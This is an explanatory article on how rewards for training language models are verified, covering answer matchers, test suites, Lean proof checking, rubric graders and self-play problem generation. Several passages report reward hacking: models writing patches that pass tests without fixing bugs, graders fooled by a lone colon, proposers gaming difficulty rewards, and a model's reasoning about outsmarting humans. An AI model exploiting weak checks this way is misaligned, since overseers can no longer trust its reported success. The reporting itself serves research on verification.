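In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

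A sudoku has the first four properties. Filling in the grid can take an hour, but a program can check the rows, columns and boxes instantly. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons has all five, because the size of the outer hexagon serves as a score. The fifth property, a graded score, is helpful but not required. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks lack it and suggests averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples.

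Other tasks are at least as hard to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good test suite, can make checking easier.

Wei's example of building a site like Instagram is less convincing. The work takes a team of engineers years, while a layperson can supposedly verify quickly that the site works. A layperson can check visible features, such as whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or loses data under heavy traffic.

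A check must also be hard to pass by luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Guessing adds 22.5 percentage points to its score, so 69% of the rewarded answers are guesses. If every answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, blind guessing adds about 0.09 points, and fewer than 1% of the rewarded answers are guesses.

The model must also solve the problem some of the time. Even a perfect proof checker can't help a model learn from an unsolved conjecture until an attempt succeeds. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that to practice a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Starting over is easy with a mathematics problem but not with a negotiation, where the other side remembers the first attempt.

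As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei also says, a benchmark that is hard to mark would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore show rapid progress on checkable tasks but provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Matching a final answer

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Researchers often report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

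An answer matcher finds the boxed answer, strips the formatting, and compares the rest with the reference answer as text, numbers or algebraic expressions. The main difficulty is that the same answer can be written in many ways. The matcher must treat 1/2 as equal to 0.5, "3 hours" as equal to "180 minutes", and an interval as equivalent to the corresponding pair of inequalities.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used matchers on a strong open model's answers to problems from four mathematics collections. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86%, so about one correct answer in seven would have received no reward. Recall was 78% on the most difficult collection and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell when stronger models wrote the answers, because they solved harder problems, whose answers are more difficult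 to match.

Some published error rates look much worse because they are calculated as a share of rejected answers rather than of all correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a matcher had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. For example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 problems right, a matcher with 86% recall rejects 98 right answers along with the 300 wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 14%, but about 25% of the answers it rejects are correct. In the *TinyV* data, the most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

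Many failures of answer-matching programs have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote thousands of reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period at the end, and submitted them to four matchers. The matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, yet they disagreed on half of the cases. Under one of these settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Models produce such variants less often than Xin did, so these figures show where matchers are weak but don't predict how often they fail in training.

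Xin also found false positives from a matcher that accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer. That tolerance is sensible for rounding, but it accepts every off-by-one answer when the reference is 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000. The matcher rejected all off-by-one answers for smaller references.

Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, so it would accept the solution to the prime problem that makes two errors and arrives at 77. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), points out that this is a false positive if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if the goal is only the right answer.

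### Running tests on a program

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code on chosen inputs and checks the results. This method can miss errors because a test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The model writes the first two lines below, and the last three are the tests.

```python
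def is_leap_year(y):
    return y % 4 == 0

assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

All three tests pass, so the verifier gives a reward of 1, but the program is wrong. It returns `True` for 1900, which was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The tests miss this error because the century year they include, 2000, is divisible by 400.

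Adding random tests helps little. The program gets only six of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399 wrong, so a test of twenty randomly chosen years would miss the error 86% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of catching it takes about 400 random tests, whereas a single test of the year 1900 is enough. The quality of a test suite therefore depends more on whether somebody anticipated the likely mistakes than on the number of tests.

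The same thing happens in standard benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts the model had.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for similar gaps in larger tasks, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests and the fix that the project adopted. Rajan asked a language model to write changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared their behavior with that of the real fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a change that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Not all of these changes were harmful,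 and the difference appeared in a case described in the bug report on only 8.2% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Those figures come from a deliberate search for loopholes. To estimate how often wrong fixes pass in ordinary use, Rajan took 873 solutions from the data behind an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests but differed in their code from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix in a case that the bug report describes. A language model reviewed that group and classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes and most of the other differences as harmless. The share of wrong fixes ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewing model, and no person checked the classifications. In one wrong fix, a function loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. In a second data set, 5.4% were wrong.

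Stricter tests can reject correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of them failed on the reference fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test checks for a detail that the task description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message.

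### Checking a formal proof

A formal proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key or examples. In Lean, the most widely used checker in AI research, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A lucky guess or a proof with invalid steps has practically no chance of passing.

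*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes AlphaProof, the fullest published example of training on such a check. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search procedure. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a human-written library of Lean mathematics.

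Next came reinforcement learning, which requires a very large number of problems. Few exist in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. The training loop then worked as follows:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement, sets a computing budget, and asks AlphaProof either to prove or to disprove it.
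2. The network suggests several next steps, called tactics, and estimates how much of the proof remains.
3. A search procedure tries the promising tactics. Lean carries out each one and returns what is left to prove, and the search continues from there.
4. If the search completes a proof or disproof, Lean verifies it.
5. The network trains on the successful attempts, which improves both its suggestions and its estimates. The next searches use the improved network.

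The reward is −1 per tactic rather than the usual 1 or 0, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts, which encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. For example, if one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, the score from that point is −5 instead of −8.

Many of the 80 million machine-translated statements probably don't match the original problems, and some are false. Allowing disproofs makes even the false ones usable for training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it as reliably as it can for a correct translation.

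Reinforcement learning took about 80,000 days of computing on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, spread over many chips. Hubert and colleagues then tested the system on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Average computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Undergraduate competition (Putnam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
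| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

For the extra training in the last two rows, the system generated many variants of a hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and ran the same loop on them before returning to the original. The loop requires the model to succeed sometimes, and the model may solve some of the variants even when it cannot solve the original.

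At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Experts still translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. The accuracy of these translations mattered because Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether the statement expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) shows how easily such translations go wrong.

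A true statement about integers can become false when written in Lean with natural numbers. For example, $a-b+b=a$ holds for all integers, but Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2-3=0$. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the left side is therefore 3 instead of 2. Other errors make a theorem too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that asks for an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but whose Lean version required only the inequality. In another Lean version, the assumptions contradicted each other, which made the proof trivial because anything follows from a contradiction.

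Automated checks of five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, produced 4,833 findings. Many of these are only warnings, and the same problem can appear in several variants, so the count is not an error rate. But in 398 cases the check mechanically proved a defect, for example by finding a counterexample to a supposed theorem.

### Constraints, games and simulators

Code can also check some instructions about form. If the prompt asks for at least 300 words and no commas, a few lines of code can count the words and search for commas. The code makes errors when it defines a term differently from ordinary usage. For example, a program that counts sentences by counting periods finds two in "Dr. Lee arrived." More seriously, the check covers only the constraint, so 300 words of nonsense without commas would pass. These checks therefore work best alongside another reward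 that covers the content.

Games are well suited to automatic checking because the rules determine who won. Hubert and colleagues modeled AlphaProof on AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi to a superhuman level by playing against itself. A system can practice a game by starting every match from the same position, whereas a system that proves theorems needs a new statement each time. The result of a game can still be a noisy measure of how good individual moves were. In poker, a bad call sometimes wins the hand, and it takes many hands to show that the call was a mistake.

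Simulators extend automatic checking to engineering and science by calculating what a design would do. The check is only as good as the simulator's model of the world. If a simulated floor has too much friction, a robot controller can score well in the simulator and slip on a real floor. This problem is smaller when the checking program measures the actual goal. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, handles problems like hexagon packing, where scoring doesn't require approximating the physical world.

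### Comparing answers with a language model

Reference answers in law, biology or economics are often phrases, which rule-based matchers handle badly. The usual remedy is to have a language model decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. *General-Reasoner* (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short answers from many subjects and trained a small model to make this comparison. According to *RLPR* (2025), this verifier was derived from the much larger Gemini 2.0.

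Huang and colleagues tested the General-Reasoner verifier on the mathematics answers that a rule-based matcher had not accepted. It had 90% precision and 86% recall, compared with 84% and 51% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters that had not been trained for verification. These results suggest using rules to accept the easy cases and a model to check the rest. Such a hybrid raised recall by about 3 percentage points over the rules alone and kept precision above 98%.

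Verifier accuracy varies by subject. In *VerifyBench* (2025), the best trained verifier was right on 96% of chemistry cases, 94% of physics cases and 90% of biology cases. General-purpose models were better at recognizing unusual forms of an answer but accepted more wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates that show how differently verifiers can fail. In this table, the first rate is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and the second is the share of right answers it rejects.

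| Verifier and test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher, competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as verifier, same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The rule-based matcher rejects some correct answers but accepts no wrong ones. The language model makes both errors and is much more likely to accept a wrong answer. Not all learned verifiers lean toward acceptance. AceMath-7B-RM does not, although its figures come from a different test with artificially corrupted answers. Gupta and Joshi caution that almost all such error rates come from fixed collections of answers, whereas a model's answers change during training. Some language-model verifiers accept an answer that consists of a single colon, and a model in training can discover this weakness.

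Another approach keeps the reference answer but removes the matcher. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) has the model write its reasoning, then uses the probability the model assigns to the reference answer as the reward. If that probability is 60%, the reward is 0.6, which is the average reward an exact matcher would give if the model answered many times after the same reasoning. The method matched or outperformed training with a model-based verifier on several benchmarks. It avoids the false positives of a language-model verifier but, like exact matching, produces false negatives, because it gives little reward for a correct answer worded differently from the reference.

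### Rubrics

For many requests, no short reference answer exists. A good reply to a medical question may need to mention a danger sign, ask about symptoms and avoid alarming the patient unnecessarily. A rubric breaks this into a list of criteria, each with a weight, and a grader model decides which ones the reply meets. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the usual formula:

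$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,V(x,y,c_j)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is a criterion, $w_j$ is its weight, and $V$ is 1 if the grader marks the reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as meeting the criterion and 0 if not. Negative weights penalize unwanted behavior. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Suppose someone describes a sudden, severe headache, and the rubric has four criteria:

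| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends emergency care | +10 |
| Asks about fever or a stiff neck | +4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Presents one diagnosis as certain | −6 |

Reply A recommends emergency care in plain language but confidently announces a diagnosis, so it scores $(10+2-6)/16=0.375$. Reply B uses technical language and only recommends emergency care, so it scores $10/16=0.625$. Training would favor B. If the grader overlooked the diagnosis in A, A would score $12/16=0.75$ and training would favor A instead.

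The ranking can also change without a grading error. If the rubric's author had given the diagnosis a weight of −1 instead of −6, reply A would score 0.69 and again beat B. Nothing in the problem determines which weight is right.

Plesner and colleagues call rubric-based rewards "semi-verifiable" because the arithmetic is exact, but people or models choose the criteria and weights, and a model judges whether the reply meets them. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and missed 6.8% of those that replies did meet. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates measure disagreement with a panel of stronger models, which can also be wrong. In what Plesner and colleagues describe as only a small check, two experts reviewed 50 verdicts by one of the study's strongest graders, and neither found an error.

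A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model was trained with a strong grader, but judges comparing replies without the rubric chose the untrained model's replies on 78.4% of prompts. The judges were language models, so the figure calls for some caution, but it suggests that replies can meet the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

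Rubrics also weaken the cost argument for automatic checking. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 medical replies costs about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, which judged one criterion at a time, and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B, which judged up to three at once. Both are probably cheaper than hiring doctors, but both cost far more than comparing two numbers, which costs almost nothing.

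### What resists checking

Taste is difficult to check because people disagree about what a good result is, and the disagreement isn't a mistake that better data would remove. This is a problem even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues write that giving AI a sense of mathematical taste, interest or beauty remains an open question.

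Advice is hard to check for a different reason. It may take ten years to learn whether a person should have changed careers, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed. The same is true of long-term business strategy and policy. Asking people how satisfied they are after a conversation would provide a faster signal, but it would measure how much the advice pleased them.

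On contested moral and political questions, a grader can consistently apply a rubric that records one group's position. This reliably checks whether an answer agrees with that group, but people with other values have no reason to treat the score as a measure of quality.

A program can check only part of most open-ended work. It can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and that the quotations are accurate, but not that the argument would persuade a judge. Training only on the parts that can be checked may help, provided that it doesn't reward briefs with many accurate citations and a poor argument.

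Researchers disagree about how many more tasks will become automatically checkable. Wei expects AI to solve nearly everything that people can measure, and emphasizes that preparation can make more tasks measurable. The results from General-Reasoner, rubrics and the methods without a matcher all support the view that verified rewards can work beyond mathematics and code. But these results cover only part of each subject, because a legal or medical question with a short reference answer is closer to an exam question than to the work of a lawyer or doctor. Rubrics can cover more tasks, but only by relying on judgment again.

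In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities.

The two sides are closer on the present gap than they seem, since Wei also predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks. They disagree about whether the gap will last. It could narrow if skills learned on checkable problems, such as planning or noticing one's own errors, carry over to work that no program can check, or if graders improve enough to stand in for experts. Neither is easy to establish, because progress on open-ended tasks is hard to measure for the same reason that these tasks are hard to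 train on. A benchmark that a program can mark leaves out much of what makes the tasks open-ended, while human experts are slow, expensive and may disagree.

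## Experiments that remove human-written solutions and problems

Researchers have removed human work from post-training in stages. In 2022 and 2023, they kept human-written problems and reference answers but trained the model on its own solutions. Since 2025, they have also had the model write the problems and used a program to check them.

### The first self-training loops

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reason step by step without collecting thousands of worked solutions. For most tasks, they wrote only about ten. With these examples in its prompt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question. The researchers kept the attempts with the right answer and fine-tuned the original model on them. The improved model then attempted the questions again, and they repeated the process until accuracy stopped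 rising.

Zelikman and colleagues also wanted the model to learn from questions it got wrong, so they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. For example, one question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, and they marked "grocery cart" as correct in the prompt. They removed the hint before fine-tuning, so the model trained as if it had found the answer unaided. They call this rationalization.

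| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give only the answer | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

A GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, fine-tuned to give only the answer, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA. Hints also sped up learning in arithmetic. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from below 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model had to master adding numbers of one length before it could learn to add longer ones.

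The fine-tuned comparison model learned from answers alone, so part of the gain must come from writing out any reasoning at all. These results therefore don't show that a model's own solutions are better than human ones. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a fifth of random guesses pass the filter regardless of the reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to get more training data, more right answers came with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. GPT-2 was too weak to use as a starting model, even for arithmetic.

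Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether training on model-written solutions as well as human ones improves accuracy. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 new solutions per question from the fine-tuned models. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Then they fine-tuned the base model on the human and generated solutions together. This method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

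The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing. It generated about 89 correct solutions per question, but only 2.8 of them were distinct, compared with 5.3 for the smallest model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the total. Training the smallest model on solutions pooled from several models supported this, raising its accuracy to 49.3%.

Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in 2023, which repeats the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning. According to Singh and colleagues, ReST uses a graded score and raises the passing threshold in successive fine-tuning steps. It still relies on human data, because it starts from a fine-tuned model and mixes human-written outputs into the training set.

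### Training without human solutions

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST and dropped the human-written outputs from the training set. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets that were hard at the time: 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming problem. The researchers kept at most ten passing solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training set, and restarted fine-tuning from the base model each round.

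On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 points for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The larger model gained slightly more on both benchmarks, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Models trained on their own solutions clearly outperformed those trained on the human solutions.

That comparison favored the model's solutions, because each problem had up to ten model-written solutions but usually only one human solution. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a matched test on about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. One copy of the model trained on a single human solution per question and another on a single model-written solution, chosen at random from the correct ones. The copy trained on model-written solutions still did better. Using many solutions per question and several rounds improved the result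 further.

Several rounds also worked better than one large round. A single round with three times as many solutions from the base model reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Later rounds sample from an improved model, which may explain the difference. But the difference is only 1.6 points, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure random variation. In another test, using 4,000 questions produced a slightly worse model than using 2,000, which they attribute to such variation.

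On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round of training while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many problems as MATH. Performance on HumanEval, which was not part of the training data, also fell. However, the models showed no major decline on a broad set of reasoning tasks. On a Hungarian high-school mathematics exam, the largest model trained on MATH outscored every other model in the comparison except GPT-4.

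### Why a model's own solutions might work better

Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model already writes. A human solution may skip steps or use wording to which the model assigns a low probability. In supervised fine-tuning, a token with a probability of 1% contributes $\ln 100$, or 4.6, to the loss, while a token with a probability of 90% contributes 0.1. Fine-tuning on human text may therefore change the model largely to fit unfamiliar wording and disrupt useful behavior in the process. A correct solution from the model consists mostly of probable tokens, so training on it can make a successful line of reasoning more common without changing much else.

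A further experiment partly supports this idea. Singh and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on solutions written by the largest one. This worked better than training on human solutions, even with only one solution per question and fewer questions. With several solutions per question, it also worked better than training the smaller model on its own solutions. They attribute this second advantage to the larger model having solved more questions. So a model's own text isn't always the best training material, although text from a related model may still resemble it more than human text does.

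Other possible explanations are that model-written solutions spell out more steps or follow a more consistent format. A more direct test would compare human-written and model-written solutions that have the same probability under the model.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the method still relies on people for the problems and the reward, but 1,000 MATH questions were enough for a significant gain.

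### A model that writes its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model both propose coding tasks and solve them, so training needed no outside problems or answers. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), builds each task from a program, an input and an output. Suppose the model proposes this program with the input `[3, 4, 7, 10]`:

```python
def f(xs):
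    return sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)
```

The program adds up the even numbers. A Python executor runs it and gets 14, which becomes the reference answer. The model then practices three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output, 14.
- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find a suitable input. The executor runs the program on the model's answer, so `[14]` and `[6, 8]` also pass.
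- **Induction.** Given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, write the program. The executor tests it on pairs that the model has not seen.

The executor also rejects proposed programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the model's earlier tasks and an instruction to propose a different one. The process started from a single program that returns its input.

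The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a task the model solves once gets a reward of 0.875, one it solves four times gets 0.5, and one it solves seven times gets 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. A task the model never solves gets no reward, which discourages proposing impossible tasks.

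### How well self-posed problems compare

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. The table gives the main results for 7-billion-parameter models, grouped by starting model. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Training | Human-supplied examples | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
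|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0 | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AZR | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 0 | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
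| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AZR | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

The coder version of AZR scored 50.4, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best model trained on human-supplied problems, but the two started from different models. When both started from the same general-purpose Qwen model, Open-Reasoner-Zero beat AZR by 1.8 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on human-supplied problems gained 4.5 points and AZR gained 3.2. Self-posed problems were therefore competitive with human-supplied ones, but not consistently better.

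The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because AZR trained only on code. The coder version gained 15.2 points, while models trained on human-supplied coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Some of the benchmarks are small, however. The coder version's rise from 6.7% to 20% on the 2024 AIME means it solved six of the 30 problems instead of two. The version that started from the general-purpose Qwen scored 38.4 in mathematics, compared with 37.0 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. AZR thus roughly matched conventional post-training in mathematics without its data, but both may have brought out much the same ability from the base model.

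Larger models gained more. The overall score of the coder models rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

Learning to propose tasks improved the results only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on solving, the overall score fell by 1.4 points. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered it by 3 points, which suggests that variety mattered more. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward so that it was highest at a success rate of 50%, and accuracy fell by 2%. They still regard the proposer as the most promising part to improve, partly because its tasks became harder during training.

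"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of task and built the executor. Training without human-written problems also still needs oversight. During training, the Llama model produced reasoning that included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for further work on safety.

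### Grounding problems in human code and open questions

A Python executor can tell a model what a program does, but not what programs people need. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, argue that training like AZR's cannot teach anything beyond the rules of the environment and what the model already knows. Someone who could only interact with a Python interpreter might learn every detail of Python, they point out, but not the knowledge contained in real software projects. Their method therefore starts from existing code. (The first author is Yuxiang Wei, not Jason Wei, who formulated the verifier's law.)

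One model plays two roles. As the bug injector, it explores a project, finds out how to run its tests, and breaks the code. It also removes or weakens some tests to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the tests passed before the change and that some now fail. As the solver, the model receives the broken project and the missing tests, and has to repair the code. Some failed repairs become new bugs, which resemble the mistakes programmers make when fixing code.

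This training started from a version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and it added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a comparison model that used the same software environments but had human-written or human-selected bug reports and tests. This is a stronger comparison than AZR's headline result because both models had the same starting point and training settings. The benchmarks also describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play model had not practiced on. The experiment shows that human bug reports can be replaced, but the training still relied on code and original tests written by people.

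Other researchers have extended self-posed problems to search and optimization. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model proposes questions and another learns to answer them with a search tool, without human-written questions or answers. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model writes an optimization problem as a short story, then has to turn the story back into equations and a working program. The method drops problems that the model solves in none or all of eight attempts, and gives half of the sampling weight to those it solves only once or twice.

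Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, had a model write its own problems as steps toward solving problems that people care about. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean. For each unsolved target, one copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a simpler, related problem. A second copy, the solver, attempted both, and Lean checked the proofs. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the product of this score and a measure of useful difficulty.

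Bailey and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that this method would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning. The new method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that their ordinary run never solved, although it used twice as many attempts. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version solved with four attempts per target. That comparison is uneven because the smaller model made about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those on the related problems, and trained on its successes.

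### Where training on self-posed problems stalls

Progress in these loops often slows or stops, even though the proposer can always write another problem. Researchers have found several causes.

The proposer can learn to write problems that earn a high reward but teach little. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, over 80% of the proposer's statements without the guide eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more solvable problems to practice on but made less progress on the targets. Wei and colleagues found that with a simple prompt, the bug injector mostly made superficial one-line changes. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes to the project led to better training.

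The guide's measured benefit was small. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the guide, a difference not much larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty in their estimates. Access to the unsolved targets mattered more. Without the targets or a guide, the proposer wrote problems that gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the targets but did not learn helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems it wrote.

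The solver can also start giving almost the same answer every time. It then solves each problem either always or never, and the proposer receives no reward in either case. Bailey and colleagues saw this with CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. Adding self-posed problems to CISPO made essentially no difference. They had more success with a method that trains only on correct solutions to problems the solver gets right at most half the time. Chae and colleagues also found that AZR's outputs became less varied during training, though more slowly when the proposer did not learn.

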